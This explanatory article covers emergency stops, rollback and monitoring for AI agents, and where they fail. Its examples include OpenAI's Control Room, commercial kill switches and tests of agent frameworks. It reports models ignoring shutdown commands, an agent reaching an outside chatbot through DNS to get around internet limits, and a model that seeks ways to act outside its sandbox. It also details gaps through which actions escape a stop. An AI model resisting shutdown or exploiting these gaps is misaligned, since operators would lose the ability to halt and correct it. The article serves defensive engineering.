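# Kill switches and rollback for AI agents: why emergency stops fail under stress and what makes them reliable

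## What stopping, undoing and watching an agent involve

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, which let it search files, send messages, change database records and make payments, often faster than a person can follow. Operators have three kinds of control over an agent that goes wrong. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets a person or a monitor (a program that watches the agent) halt the agent quickly. Rollback undoes the agent's changes to a system by returning the system to an earlier state. Observability is the ability to tell what the agent is doing and has done, using logs, traces and alerts.

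The term "kill switch" covers several different mechanisms. Those listed by Stephen Bigelow in a guide for the technology publisher TechTarget include a dashboard button, a hard stop that cuts the agent's network connections and revokes its keys, a quarantine that suspends a single session, and a circuit breaker that trips automatically when, for example, spending passes a limit. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to halt them. For business software, it is unsettled whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may press the button, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes the switch, a technical artifact, from stopping, an institutional practice that requires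 someone with the authority to intervene and evidence that justifies doing so.

### One step, from the model's output to an effect

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, turns the prompt into either a message to the user or a request to call a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another request, and by then it may have repeated hundreds of times. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* shows the same process in six lines of code, with a comment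 noting that the harness is responsible for running the tool.

A model's output is only text, and nothing outside changes until other software acts on it. This matters for anyone who wants to stop an agent. Suppose a company has an agent that closes dormant customer accounts. The model outputs a request to close account 4417. The harness reads the request and passes it to a tool that holds a password for the customer database. The tool submits the change, and the database makes it permanent.

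That last moment is the commit point. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) places it at the point where the tool can no longer withdraw the action on its own, such as when it hands an e-mail over for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. Before then, an operator can discard a request that is queued or waiting for approval, with nothing to undo. Afterwards, the customer's account is closed and someone has to reopen it.

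*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the same loop more finely, into seven points where a control could observe or intervene: forming a plan, retrieving context, choosing a tool, writing its arguments, committing the action, returning the result, and sealing an audit record. Tallam considers the plan the most powerful place to intervene, since a whole sequence of actions can still be inspected there, but finds that current agent software offers the least explicit means of doing so. Existing systems mostly check at the commit, because it coincides with the call to the tool. Tallam argues from the structure of these systems, and built and measured only the component that makes the policy decisions.

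A stop can act at several points along this path. The inference engine can stop producing output, the harness can block the next tool call, or an administrator can revoke the tool's password so that the database rejects the write. Each of these halts only the actions that pass through it. Security engineers call it complete mediation when every action with an outside effect passes through the control that can block it, and ordinary agents often lack this. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

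A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and it has to be taken before the tool runs. Comparing the snapshot with the later state produces a diff, a list of what the agent changed. Restoring the snapshot reopens account 4417 but doesn't remove the closure notice from the customer's inbox. The notice is an external effect, a change outside the agent's workspace. The company can only offset it by sending another message, which is an example of a compensating action.

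The harness should log each action both before and after the commit point. If it logs only afterwards, a crash between the action and the entry can leave an account closed with no record of who closed it. If it logs only beforehand, the entry may describe something that never happened. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that re-checks permission at the moment of commit, writes the action to a journal, and only then calls the device. If an entry has no matching result, staff know which action to check. The harness can also resend the request if it carried an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeat and carry it out only once.

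The agent's own conversation is a poor substitute for such a log. It contains every request and result at first, but models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items.

### Three questions after someone presses the switch

An operator who has ordered a stop needs to know whether the agent has stopped producing output, whether its actions have stopped taking effect, and whether anyone has reversed the damage. If one of these is true, that does not mean the others are, as four situations in the account-closing example show.

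| Situation | Output stopped? | Effects stopped? | Damage reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine refuses requests while ten closures wait in a queue | Yes | No | No |
| An administrator revokes the database password | No | In the database only | No |
| Staff restore a snapshot while the agent runs on | No | No | Until the next closure |
| Staff halt the agent, clear the queue, then restore | Yes | Yes | In the database, not in inboxes |

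Restoring data before halting the agent is wasted work, because the agent can damage the data again. Revoking the agent's database password protects the database, but the agent keeps running and may still have other tools, including the one that sends e-mail.

Real systems have the same gaps. OpenAI's central stop system for research blocks further model output, but the job that requested the output may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Most operators assume they have a guarantee that no controlled action takes effect while an agent is paused or after it has been stopped. Khan calls this guarantee a barrier. An orphaned effect breaks it because the effect happens after the operator has learned that the run is cancelled. None of the six widely used frameworks Khan tested upheld the barrier in full.

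When several agents work together, halting the faulty one may come too late to prevent further harm. Zhan and colleagues ran a household service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant read the schedule, stored it in shared memory and began sending wrong commands to a desk lamp. The researchers raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users. In the median run without containment, seven wrong commands had taken effect by then and 13 more were still preventable, the first due 7.6 seconds later. Rejecting the planner's schedule at that stage prevented none of the 13, because the assistant no longer needed the planner. Stopping all the agents prevented all 13 but also shut down the assistant.

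Clearing the queue would not have helped much either. Of the 76 preventable effects in these experiments, only one came from a command the agents had already issued when the alert fired. The rest were to come from work that had not yet run. The experiments favoured the controls in one respect, because the researchers supplied the alert and its correct source, which an operator would have to find. Even so, no stop could have prevented the seven commands that took effect before the alert.

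### Stop latency

Stop latency is the time from the first harmful action to the last one. It has four parts: detection, decision, delivery of the order, and completion of actions already under way. If an agent acts at a steady rate *r*, the number of harmful actions is

*N* = *r* × (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>deliver</sub> + *t*<sub>complete</sub>).

Suppose the account-closing agent misreads a date format and starts to close active accounts at 12 writes a minute. After four minutes, an alert reaches the engineer on duty, who takes another two minutes to conclude that the closures are wrong and order a stop. The order takes 30 seconds to reach the harness, and writes already in progress take another 15 seconds to finish.

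| Interval | Length | Wrong writes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 min | 48 |
| Decision | 2 min | 24 |
| Delivery | 30 s | 6 |
| Completion | 15 s | 3 |
| Total | 6 min 45 s | 81 |

Making delivery instant saves only six writes, and 75 customers still lose their accounts. Halving the detection time saves 24. So does an automatic stop that needs no human decision, at the price of halting healthy work whenever the alert is false. The rate counts as much as the time: a limit of three writes a minute would bring the total down to about 20 with no faster switch at all, provided that detection did not slow down too. (It might, if the alert depends on the number of complaints.)

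Published figures for stopping speed usually cover only part of this span. OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's own account of its stop system, gives 35 seconds from a decision to intervene until model output halts. At the pace of the example, the agent makes seven more writes in that time, on top of the 72 it made during detection and decision. *AIR* (2026), a system that handles agent incidents automatically, reports a check time, from the triggering of a rule to the finding that an incident has occurred, a response time for containment and recovery, and an eradication time for writing a new rule against a recurrence. The check time starts when a rule fires, so harm that no rule has yet picked up is not measured. NIST's guidance on computer security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), likewise separates detection, response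 and recovery. For an agent, it is worth splitting the response further, because a slow decision needs a different remedy from a slow network.

Detection time also matters less if an agent's work is reviewed before release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a coding agent whose operators commit to removing it once they confirm that it is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims of its own. Because harmful code could reach a product before they confirm this, the paper proposes holding all of the agent's code until it passes review. If harmful code still got through, operators would trace every contribution the agent had made since the last clean baseline, remove it from every build and check it again.

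Such a gate slows the agent down. At 12 writes a minute, a reviewer has five seconds for each, and Khan estimates that human decisions take seconds to minutes. A reviewer who needs half a minute per closure limits the agent to two a minute. That may be acceptable for closing accounts, but it would make many other agents too slow to be useful.

### What "under stress" covers

Stress here has two senses. One is the pressure on people, who have to decide quickly on incomplete information, often without being sure that the decision is theirs to make. They can have good reason to hesitate, since a stop can interrupt other services that depend on the agent, but the delay can be very long. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a training run that September did not stop automatically as expected, confusion followed over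 whether it should have, and staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

The other sense concerns the machinery, which may be overloaded or partly broken when it is needed. Bigelow describes a network fault that blocks the stop order and leaves the agent running. Heavy load can also delay commands. In pilot runs of the system by Zhan and colleagues, 99% of control commands went through within 329 milliseconds even at the slowest of three sites, and the researchers planned for 400. In the main runs, bursts of queued messages raised that figure to 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site. A runaway agent can cause such bursts itself if its traffic shares a queue with the stop order, so a latency measured under light load is probably too optimistic.

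If the control itself breaks, a fail-closed design blocks the agent, while a fail-open design lets it continue. Tallam makes fail-closed the default, which protects against a lost connection but stops the agent whenever the control fails. The two kinds of stress also make each other worse. Logs from an overloaded system arrive late, and an engineer who presses the stop button and sees no change cannot tell whether the command is delayed or lost.

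Several kinds of evidence show how stops perform under these conditions. Analysis of a design can establish which actions a control is able to reach, as long as the real system matches the design. Software tests can prove that a particular version lets an action through, and others can repeat them exactly, but Khan notes that they show only that a failure exists and how it works, not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Measurements of monitoring give rates of missed and false alarms for the cases the testers chose. Studies of people under pressure come largely from other fields, such as aviation, and apply to agent operators only as far as the tasks are alike. Incident reports describe real events, but they are a selective sample. Perez, using two language models to code the records, found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, but this is not a failure rate for kill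 switches because a fault that someone stopped within seconds is seldom recorded in such a collection. Drills, and the periodic trials that engineers call proof tests, come closest to showing whether a particular switch works with a particular staff, though people who expect a drill may react faster than they would to an unexpected emergency at night.

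## Where a stop can act and what it leaves running

An operator can try to stop an agent at six points: in its conversation, in the process that runs it, where it receives model output, through its credentials, on its network, or at a gate in front of each action. A stop near the model prevents further planning but can do little about requests already sent. Those requests can be caught by a stop near the tools, although the agent can still make new ones. For example, the agent described earlier, which closes 12 dormant accounts a minute, might have ten closures waiting in a queue when the engineer on duty decides to stop it.

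### Telling the agent to stop

The engineer can type a message telling the agent to stop. The harness adds the message to the prompt, and the model reads it the next time the harness queries the engine. If a tool is running, the message usually has to wait for the tool to return, so a ten-minute database query can delay the message by ten minutes. The queued closures go ahead in the meantime, because the message changes nothing outside the conversation. This is the only kind of stop that lets an agent, if it obeys, finish the account it is working on and list the ones it has closed.

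A stop order sent to the model works only if the model reads it correctly and follows it. In a long run, the harness can also drop the order when it shortens the conversation. Some tested models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* (2025), so a stop should not need the agent's cooperation.

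### Ending the process

If the engineer has access to the machine, she can end the harness's process, the running program. This stops the loop at once, so there are no more prompts or tool calls. Finding the right machine may take longer than giving the command. The ten queued closures still go through because they belong to other software, and any script the agent started in the background may survive as a separate process. Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts others when they stop, so the agent may resume within seconds if the harness saved its progress. CrowdStrike, a security company that sells a kill switch for agents, lists blocking a relaunch as a separate function.

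Customers of a hosted service often have no access to the process and can only ask the service to cancel the job. In Galtea's service, according to its documentation page *Cancel a job*, cancelling a queued job removes it before it runs. A running job receives a signal but stops only at its next checkpoint, and whatever it has created by then remains. The delay therefore depends on how far apart the checkpoints are.

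The word "cancelled" can also mislead. Sanjeet (2025), a developer using Microsoft's Azure cloud, cancelled a background request to a model, but a few minutes later it showed as completed, with the full response attached. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum called this a known limitation. This is one user's report, but it suggests checking whether the work has ended as well as checking the status field.

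Ending a process also works only if the operating system and hardware carry out the command. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, objects that most safety work assumes they will. In remarks reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he called for kill switches built into computing clusters, along with telemetry that reveals abnormal behaviour.

### Refusing model output

Operators can stop an agent from choosing further actions by blocking its model's output. They can do this at the inference engine or at a gateway, a server through which a company routes its traffic to AI models, without knowing which machine the agent runs on. The harness keeps running, but each query to the model fails. Tool calls that the model has already requested still go ahead, and the agent can continue if it finds another model that the block does not cover.

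OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, is a stop of this kind. It covers the company's research, including training experiments, evaluations and data processing. Customers use separate, more centralised infrastructure, where OpenAI could already take models down, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the sequence as follows.

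1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe) and returns a job identifier.
2. The code attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine sends the identifier to Control Room and asks whether the job may continue. If Control Room grants permission, the engine produces the output.
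4. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as terminated. The job's code keeps running.
5. The code asks for more output, the engine checks again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

A job may use several models, and the termination record applies to all the engines that serve it. OpenAI put the check in the engines because its research code, which is spread across many teams and changes constantly, is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Raj explains that the engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. All model output therefore passes through the check, provided that nobody runs a model outside the system. OpenAI continually looks for such models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

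The delay can last up to 35 seconds because each engine stores Control Room's recent answers in a cache and reuses them instead of checking again. If a job sends an engine 200 requests a second, reusing an answer for 35 seconds lets one check cover 7,000 requests. But a permission granted just before the stop order also remains valid until it expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. It would have to either check every request or send each termination to all the engines immediately. With the second method, an engine that missed the message would keep serving the job.

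Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it works again. The Insider reported that this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and that the company planned to extend it to the rest within days.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, according to a fuller OpenAI statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. OpenAI's summary describes the figure as the time from a decision to intervene. But if an engineer decides to stop a job and then spends two minutes looking for its identifier, the figure doesn't include those two minutes.

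A larger gap is that the stop leaves the job's own code running. If a model wrote a script an hour ago that deletes old files every five minutes, the script keeps deleting them after the stop because it needs nothing more from the model. Staff have to end the script separately and then restore the files, because Control Room doesn't undo anything. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system under different conditions, and no count of how often staff have used it or how many false alerts led to a stop. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't tell whether it holds under load.

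### Revoking credentials

An administrator can also revoke the passwords and keys that the agent's tools use. The receiving system then rejects the agent's requests, including queued ones that have not yet logged in. The agent keeps running and can still use any other credentials it has. This stop therefore depends on an accurate list of each agent's credentials and on agents not sharing them with other programs. If the account-closing agent shares a key with the payroll program, revoking that key cuts off access for both.

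Revocation can be slow to take effect. Many databases check a password only at login, so a tool that is already connected can keep writing until someone closes the session. Access tokens cause a longer delay. A login server issues the agent's tool an access token, which is a signed digital pass with an expiry time. In a common design, the service that receives the token checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the login server. This is quick and keeps the service available when the login server is down, but the service is not notified when access is revoked. The tool cannot get a new token, but the one it holds works until it expires.

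If a token lasts for time *L* and the administrator revokes access at a random moment during that time, the agent keeps its access for *L*/2 on average and *L* at worst. With one-hour tokens, the account-closing agent could close another 360 accounts on average and up to 720. Five-minute tokens would reduce this to 30 and 60, but the login server would have to issue 12 times as many tokens, and if it went down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it would halt. The service could instead check a list of revoked tokens before each action. This would remove the delay, but the list would also have to be working. Control Room's cache involves the same trade-off on a scale of seconds.

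### Cutting the network

Isolating the agent's machine from the network blocks its remote tools, its connection to a remote model and any attempt to send data out, all at once. The agent's scripts can still delete files on the machine, and other services can still carry out requests they have already accepted. Firewalls often apply a new rule only to new connections, so a transfer in progress may continue unless the administrator ends it. Isolation can also block the logs and any further commands from the operator, so companies that rely on it need a separate management connection to the machine.

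The operator has to know every route out. The Insider reports that a model OpenAI was training in September 2026 reached an outside chatbot through queries to DNS, the internet's address directory. Administrators commonly leave DNS open because most software fails without it, so a block that covers only ordinary web traffic would miss this route.

### Blocking each action at a gate

A gate sits between the harness and the tools and allows or refuses each action separately. When the engineer sets it to refuse, it can block all ten queued closures if it checks each one at the commit point. If it approved them when they joined the queue and does not recheck them, they go through. A gate that checks at the commit point adds little delay to a stop, because only actions already past that point can still take effect, so it can enforce the barrier.

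The agent keeps running behind a closed gate. It uses computing time, and the harness reports each refusal to the model, which may look for another way to do the same thing. It may find one if it has a general command line as well as the account tool. The gate is hardest to bypass when it holds the passwords and the agent has none, because a tool that goes around the gate can't log in. But every action then passes through a single component that holds every password, which makes it a bottleneck and an attractive target.

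### What commercial kill switches cover

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 for companies that run agents on their own computers. CrowdStrike claims that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. But its announcement describes termination on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, as still to come: the product stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint".

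At launch, the kill switch blocked an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected one from another company (EconoTimes, *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development*, 2026). Containment across endpoints, cloud services, identities, applications and browsers was still in development, and CrowdStrike gave no release date for endpoint termination. In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) described control over model access as a foundation for wider containment.

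On launch day, CrowdStrike's product worked much as Control Room does, by refusing model output. OpenAI runs the engines that enforce Control Room's check, whereas CrowdStrike's customers have to route each agent through a gateway. An agent that an employee has connected directly to a model provider would not be stopped. Control Room accepts stop orders from monitoring systems as well as people, while CrowdStrike requires an authorised administrator to give the order.

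Other vendors describe stops at other points. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that Straiker offers to suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security advertises a switch that disables one agent without disturbing others, and Trust3 AI advertises one that can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Because all of these carry the same name, it would help buyers to ask which of the six points a product reaches on the day they install it.

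Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said a kill switch may not reverse changes to systems, messages already sent or transactions already begun. She added, in comments reported in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), that its value depends on how quickly staff notice abnormal behaviour, which environments it covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security software.

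### Immediate and controlled stops

Stopping as fast as possible is not always safest. Machine builders have long distinguished between cutting the power and bringing a machine to rest. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and each has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Stop category | On a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
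| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | End the process and close all access immediately |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power, then cut the power | Finish the current step, then close all access |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Finish the current step and wait, with access intact |

A heavy spinning part can take longer to coast to a halt than to brake under power, which is one reason category 1 exists. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. After a category 2 stop, the machine can still move again, just as a paused agent with valid credentials can resume if the pause fails.

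Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one in batches of 1,000. For each batch, it runs a script that copies the records to the new table, commits the copies, and then deletes the originals. During the migration, the company's other programs read both tables. An engineer orders an immediate stop just after the script commits the 43rd batch and before it deletes the originals. The new table now holds 43,000 records and the old one 58,000, so 1,000 customers appear in both and will be charged twice if the billing program runs that night.

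A controlled stop would let the script delete the 1,000 originals and record batch 43 as complete before losing its access. The migration would still be unfinished, but every customer would be in exactly one table and staff would know where to resume. Better still, the script could copy and delete each batch in a single transaction, which a database either completes or cancels as a whole. An immediate stop would then leave no duplicates.

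An immediate stop is better when the migration itself is at fault. If the script is garbling addresses as it copies them, letting it finish the batch damages up to 1,000 more records. Stopping mid-batch leaves duplicates, but these are useful because the old table still has the correct version. An engineer under pressure may not know whether the migration is at fault, so it helps to choose a default stop for each kind of task beforehand.

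A controlled stop also needs a deadline, after which the system closes all access even if the step hasn't finished. Otherwise a step that hangs would postpone the stop indefinitely. Ordinary software, such as the harness or the migration script, should finish the step in an orderly way, because leaving that to the model would again make the stop depend on the agent's cooperation.

### The price of failing closed

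The more agents depend on a fail-closed control, the more disruption each breakdown causes. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage that shows the possible scale. Database maintenance brought down two copies that answered queries for the central service that authenticates users and OpenAI's internal systems. A large share of requests failed over about three and a half hours, including 75 percent of those to ChatGPT at the peak. OpenAI had not built this service as an emergency stop, but everything that needed its permission stopped when it failed. Control Room occupies a similar position in the company's research.

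Operators may not know what depends on a shared control. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) traces another incident to a faulty change on a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the models serving customers, so the change disrupted ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes.

A fail-open control avoids such outages, but it leaves agents unsupervised whenever it breaks, which gives an attacker, or an agent working around its limits, a reason to break it. Breaking a fail-closed control frees no agent, but an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can halt every agent by disabling one service. Frequent false stops also give staff a reason to build a bypass.

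Companies can decide separately for each kind of action whether it continues when the gate is down. For example, an agent could still read records while deletions and payments wait. Spare copies of the gate reduce outages, but every copy needs the list of agents that staff have stopped. For some tasks, a sudden halt is dangerous. If an agent assigns ambulances to calls, human dispatchers should take over when the gate fails, and a company without dispatchers on hand cannot safely fail closed.

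A company can extend the principle to its staff by having a run stop automatically if nobody clears an alert within a set time, so that hesitation can't keep a suspect run going indefinitely. The time limit has to suit the agent's speed, since an agent making 12 writes a minute can make 120 in ten minutes. The monitoring that raises the alerts also takes a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a 20 percent compute overhead for OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

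### Stopping one agent or all of them

When operators cannot tell which agent is at fault, they can stop the whole fleet. OpenAI did this in part after agents in its internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, but then had to check whether each workload could safely resume. The company reports that meeting its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

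A smaller example shows the trade-off. A company runs 200 agents, one of which is making 12 wrong writes a minute, and staff need 20 minutes to find it. If they let the fleet run while they search, they have 240 wrong writes to repair. If they stop all 200 agents, they prevent those errors but lose 20 minutes of work from each of the 199 healthy agents, or about 66 agent-hours in total. Stopping them all is probably better if the errors are wrong payments, but it is not if they are badly formatted notes.

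Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks products such as CrowdStrike's address the easier half of the problem. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes him as saying, "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Detection and decision accounted for 72 of the 81 wrong writes in the stop-latency example, which supports his view.

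Fast switches are still useful despite this objection, because a company that has found the faulty agent needs a way to halt it. But the objection implies that some of the money should go into telling agents apart. When 50 agents share one account, the database log shows a single name for all of them, and an administrator can only revoke access for the whole group. A separate identifier for each agent, like the one Control Room gives each job, makes the faulty agent quicker to find and lets the administrator stop it without stopping the rest. Control Room distinguishes only between jobs, so stopping one agent also cuts off any others that share its job's identifier.

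### Killing an agent or steering it back

Vendors and developers differ on whether to stop a misbehaving agent or let it correct itself. CrowdStrike favours stopping it outright. In *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026), its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, describes the choice as binary: a company either kills the agent or it does not. A person decides when to cut the agent off and when to reinstate it.

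OpenAI has used both approaches with one model, which was trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company withdrew access altogether. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then retrained the model, added a monitor that follows each run from start to finish, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. When the monitor finds a problem, it pauses the session, and the user can let the session continue.

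Many faults are misunderstandings, which is a reason to steer the agent rather than kill it. The account-closing agent misread a date format, and an engineer might correct it with one sentence. Killing an agent leaves its work unfinished and, unless the harness has saved the conversation, destroys a useful record of what it was doing. If every alert means losing a day's progress, staff will also be tempted to ignore alerts or set the monitor's threshold too high.

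A correction is only another message in the conversation, so it is no stronger than a typed order to stop. If hidden instructions on a web page led the agent astray, they are still in the conversation next to the correction. A persistent agent may also treat the correction as one more restriction to work around. OpenAI observed that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, while the new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

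The choice depends on how likely the agent is to ignore the correction. Let *K* be the cost of killing it, including lost work, and *H* the further harm it does if it ignores the correction until staff kill it after all. If *p* is the chance that it does so, steering costs *p*(*K* + *H*) on average, and is cheaper than killing only when

*p* < *K* / (*K* + *H*).

If killing the agent loses $400 of work and an ignored correction leads to $3,000 of damage, staff should steer the agent only if they put the chance that it ignores the correction below about 12 percent. They will rarely have good grounds for such an estimate in the middle of an incident. The estimate matters less when the gate is closed, because an ignored correction does much less damage if none of the agent's actions can take effect. Staff can then correct the agent, see what it tries to do next, and kill it if it requests another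 wrong closure.

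## Tests of stop controls in agent software

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build a harness, come with an approval step that pauses before a sensitive action, a cancel command and a time limit, so a company does not have to build its own gate to hold back an agent's actions. In a July 2026 preprint, Khan, an independent researcher, tested whether these stop controls work as a barrier, which he divided into four rules.

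- **Approval:** while a run waits for a decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has learned of the stop, nothing more from the run takes effect.

No framework formally specifies all this, so Khan infers it from the controls' names and documentation. According to LangGraph's documentation, for example, developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole run waits. He therefore describes his findings as a mismatch between what operators can reasonably expect and what the software does, and leaves the maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs.

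Each test is a small program in which ordinary functions replace the agent's steps, with no AI model. When a function performs an action, it adds a line to a log at the commit point, so the log shows when the action took effect and how many times. Khan set the criterion for failure before running each test. Leaving out the model removes its randomness, and the results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

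| Framework and version | Acts during approval pause | Repeats action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
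| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout late |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test. For the Python frameworks, the cancellation column covers tools that run on a separate thread.

### An action during an approval pause

Suppose a developer has put an approval gate in front of account closures. The agent asks to close account 4417 and, in the same step, to pay out the remaining balance. The framework runs the two requests side by side. (The times in this example and the next three are invented.)

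| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The framework starts both requests |
| 1 ms | The closure pauses at the gate |
| 5 ms | The payout goes through |
| 10 ms | The engineer receives a request for approval |
| 40 s | The engineer rejects it, but the money has gone |

All five implementations with an approval gate failed in this way. In each, the gate suspends only its own branch of the work. The five schedule work in four different ways, so a bug in a single scheduler cannot explain all the failures.

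The engineer could not stop the payout by deciding faster, because the framework finishes the whole step, including the payout, before it returns control to the program that could deliver the decision. Khan tested pauses from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, 20 times each, and the parallel action took effect during the pause every time. In another demonstration, a local server received a tool's real web request 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

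To find out which actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the gate in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, because the pause stops LangGraph from starting another step. None of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch took effect either. A developer can therefore protect a particular action by placing it after the gate on the same branch, but a gate on one branch does not reliably protect actions on the others.

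### An action repeated on resuming

Some frameworks resume a paused run by repeating the interrupted step from its beginning, including anything the step did before it paused. For example, if an agent notifies a customer and then asks for permission to close the account in the same step, it notifies the customer again when the run resumes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The step e-mails the customer, then pauses for approval |
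| 40 s | The engineer approves the closure |
| 41 s | The framework repeats the step and e-mails the customer again |
| 42 s | The account closes |

Repeating a step can send a second e-mail, which is a nuisance, or a second payment, which costs money. LangGraph repeats the step in both its Python and JavaScript versions, as documented. The other three frameworks that Khan tested for this keep a record of completed work and continue from there.

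Crashes can also cause software to repeat actions. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which the software may save a new checkpoint before saving the results of the step that led to it. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action, and contributors have proposed three fixes.

### An action after cancellation

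An orphaned effect can occur when the engineer cancels a run while a slow tool is working.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A tool starts a payout that takes five seconds |
| 2 s | The engineer cancels the run and sees that it has stopped |
| 5 s | The payout goes through |

Whether a running tool stops when cancelled depends on how the developer wrote it and in which programming language. Asyncio, Python's standard system for handling many tasks at once, cancels a task by raising an error inside it at the next point where it waits. A tool written for asyncio can therefore stop before it makes a payment. But many tools are ordinary blocking code, which frameworks run on a separate worker thread, and Python has no safe way to interrupt a thread from outside. In Khan's tests, asyncio tools stopped cleanly, while the same tools on worker threads still acted.

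In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept running after cancellation. The language represents unfinished work as a promise, which other code cannot interrupt. The standard cancellation mechanism, AbortSignal, only notifies the tool of a request to stop. The same tool logic that stopped cleanly in Python therefore left an orphaned effect in JavaScript, although an operator would see the same kind of cancel button in both.

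Cancellation across a network is also a request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a cancellation message. The 2025 versions of its specification say that the receiver should stop work but may ignore the message if, for example, it cannot cancel the request.

### An action after a timeout

A time limit can fail in the same way, with the added risk that the agent or its operator will try again.

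| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent requests a payout with a three-second limit |
| 3 s | The framework reports a timeout |
| 4 s | The agent requests the payout again |
| 5 s | The first payout goes through |
| 9 s | The second payout goes through |

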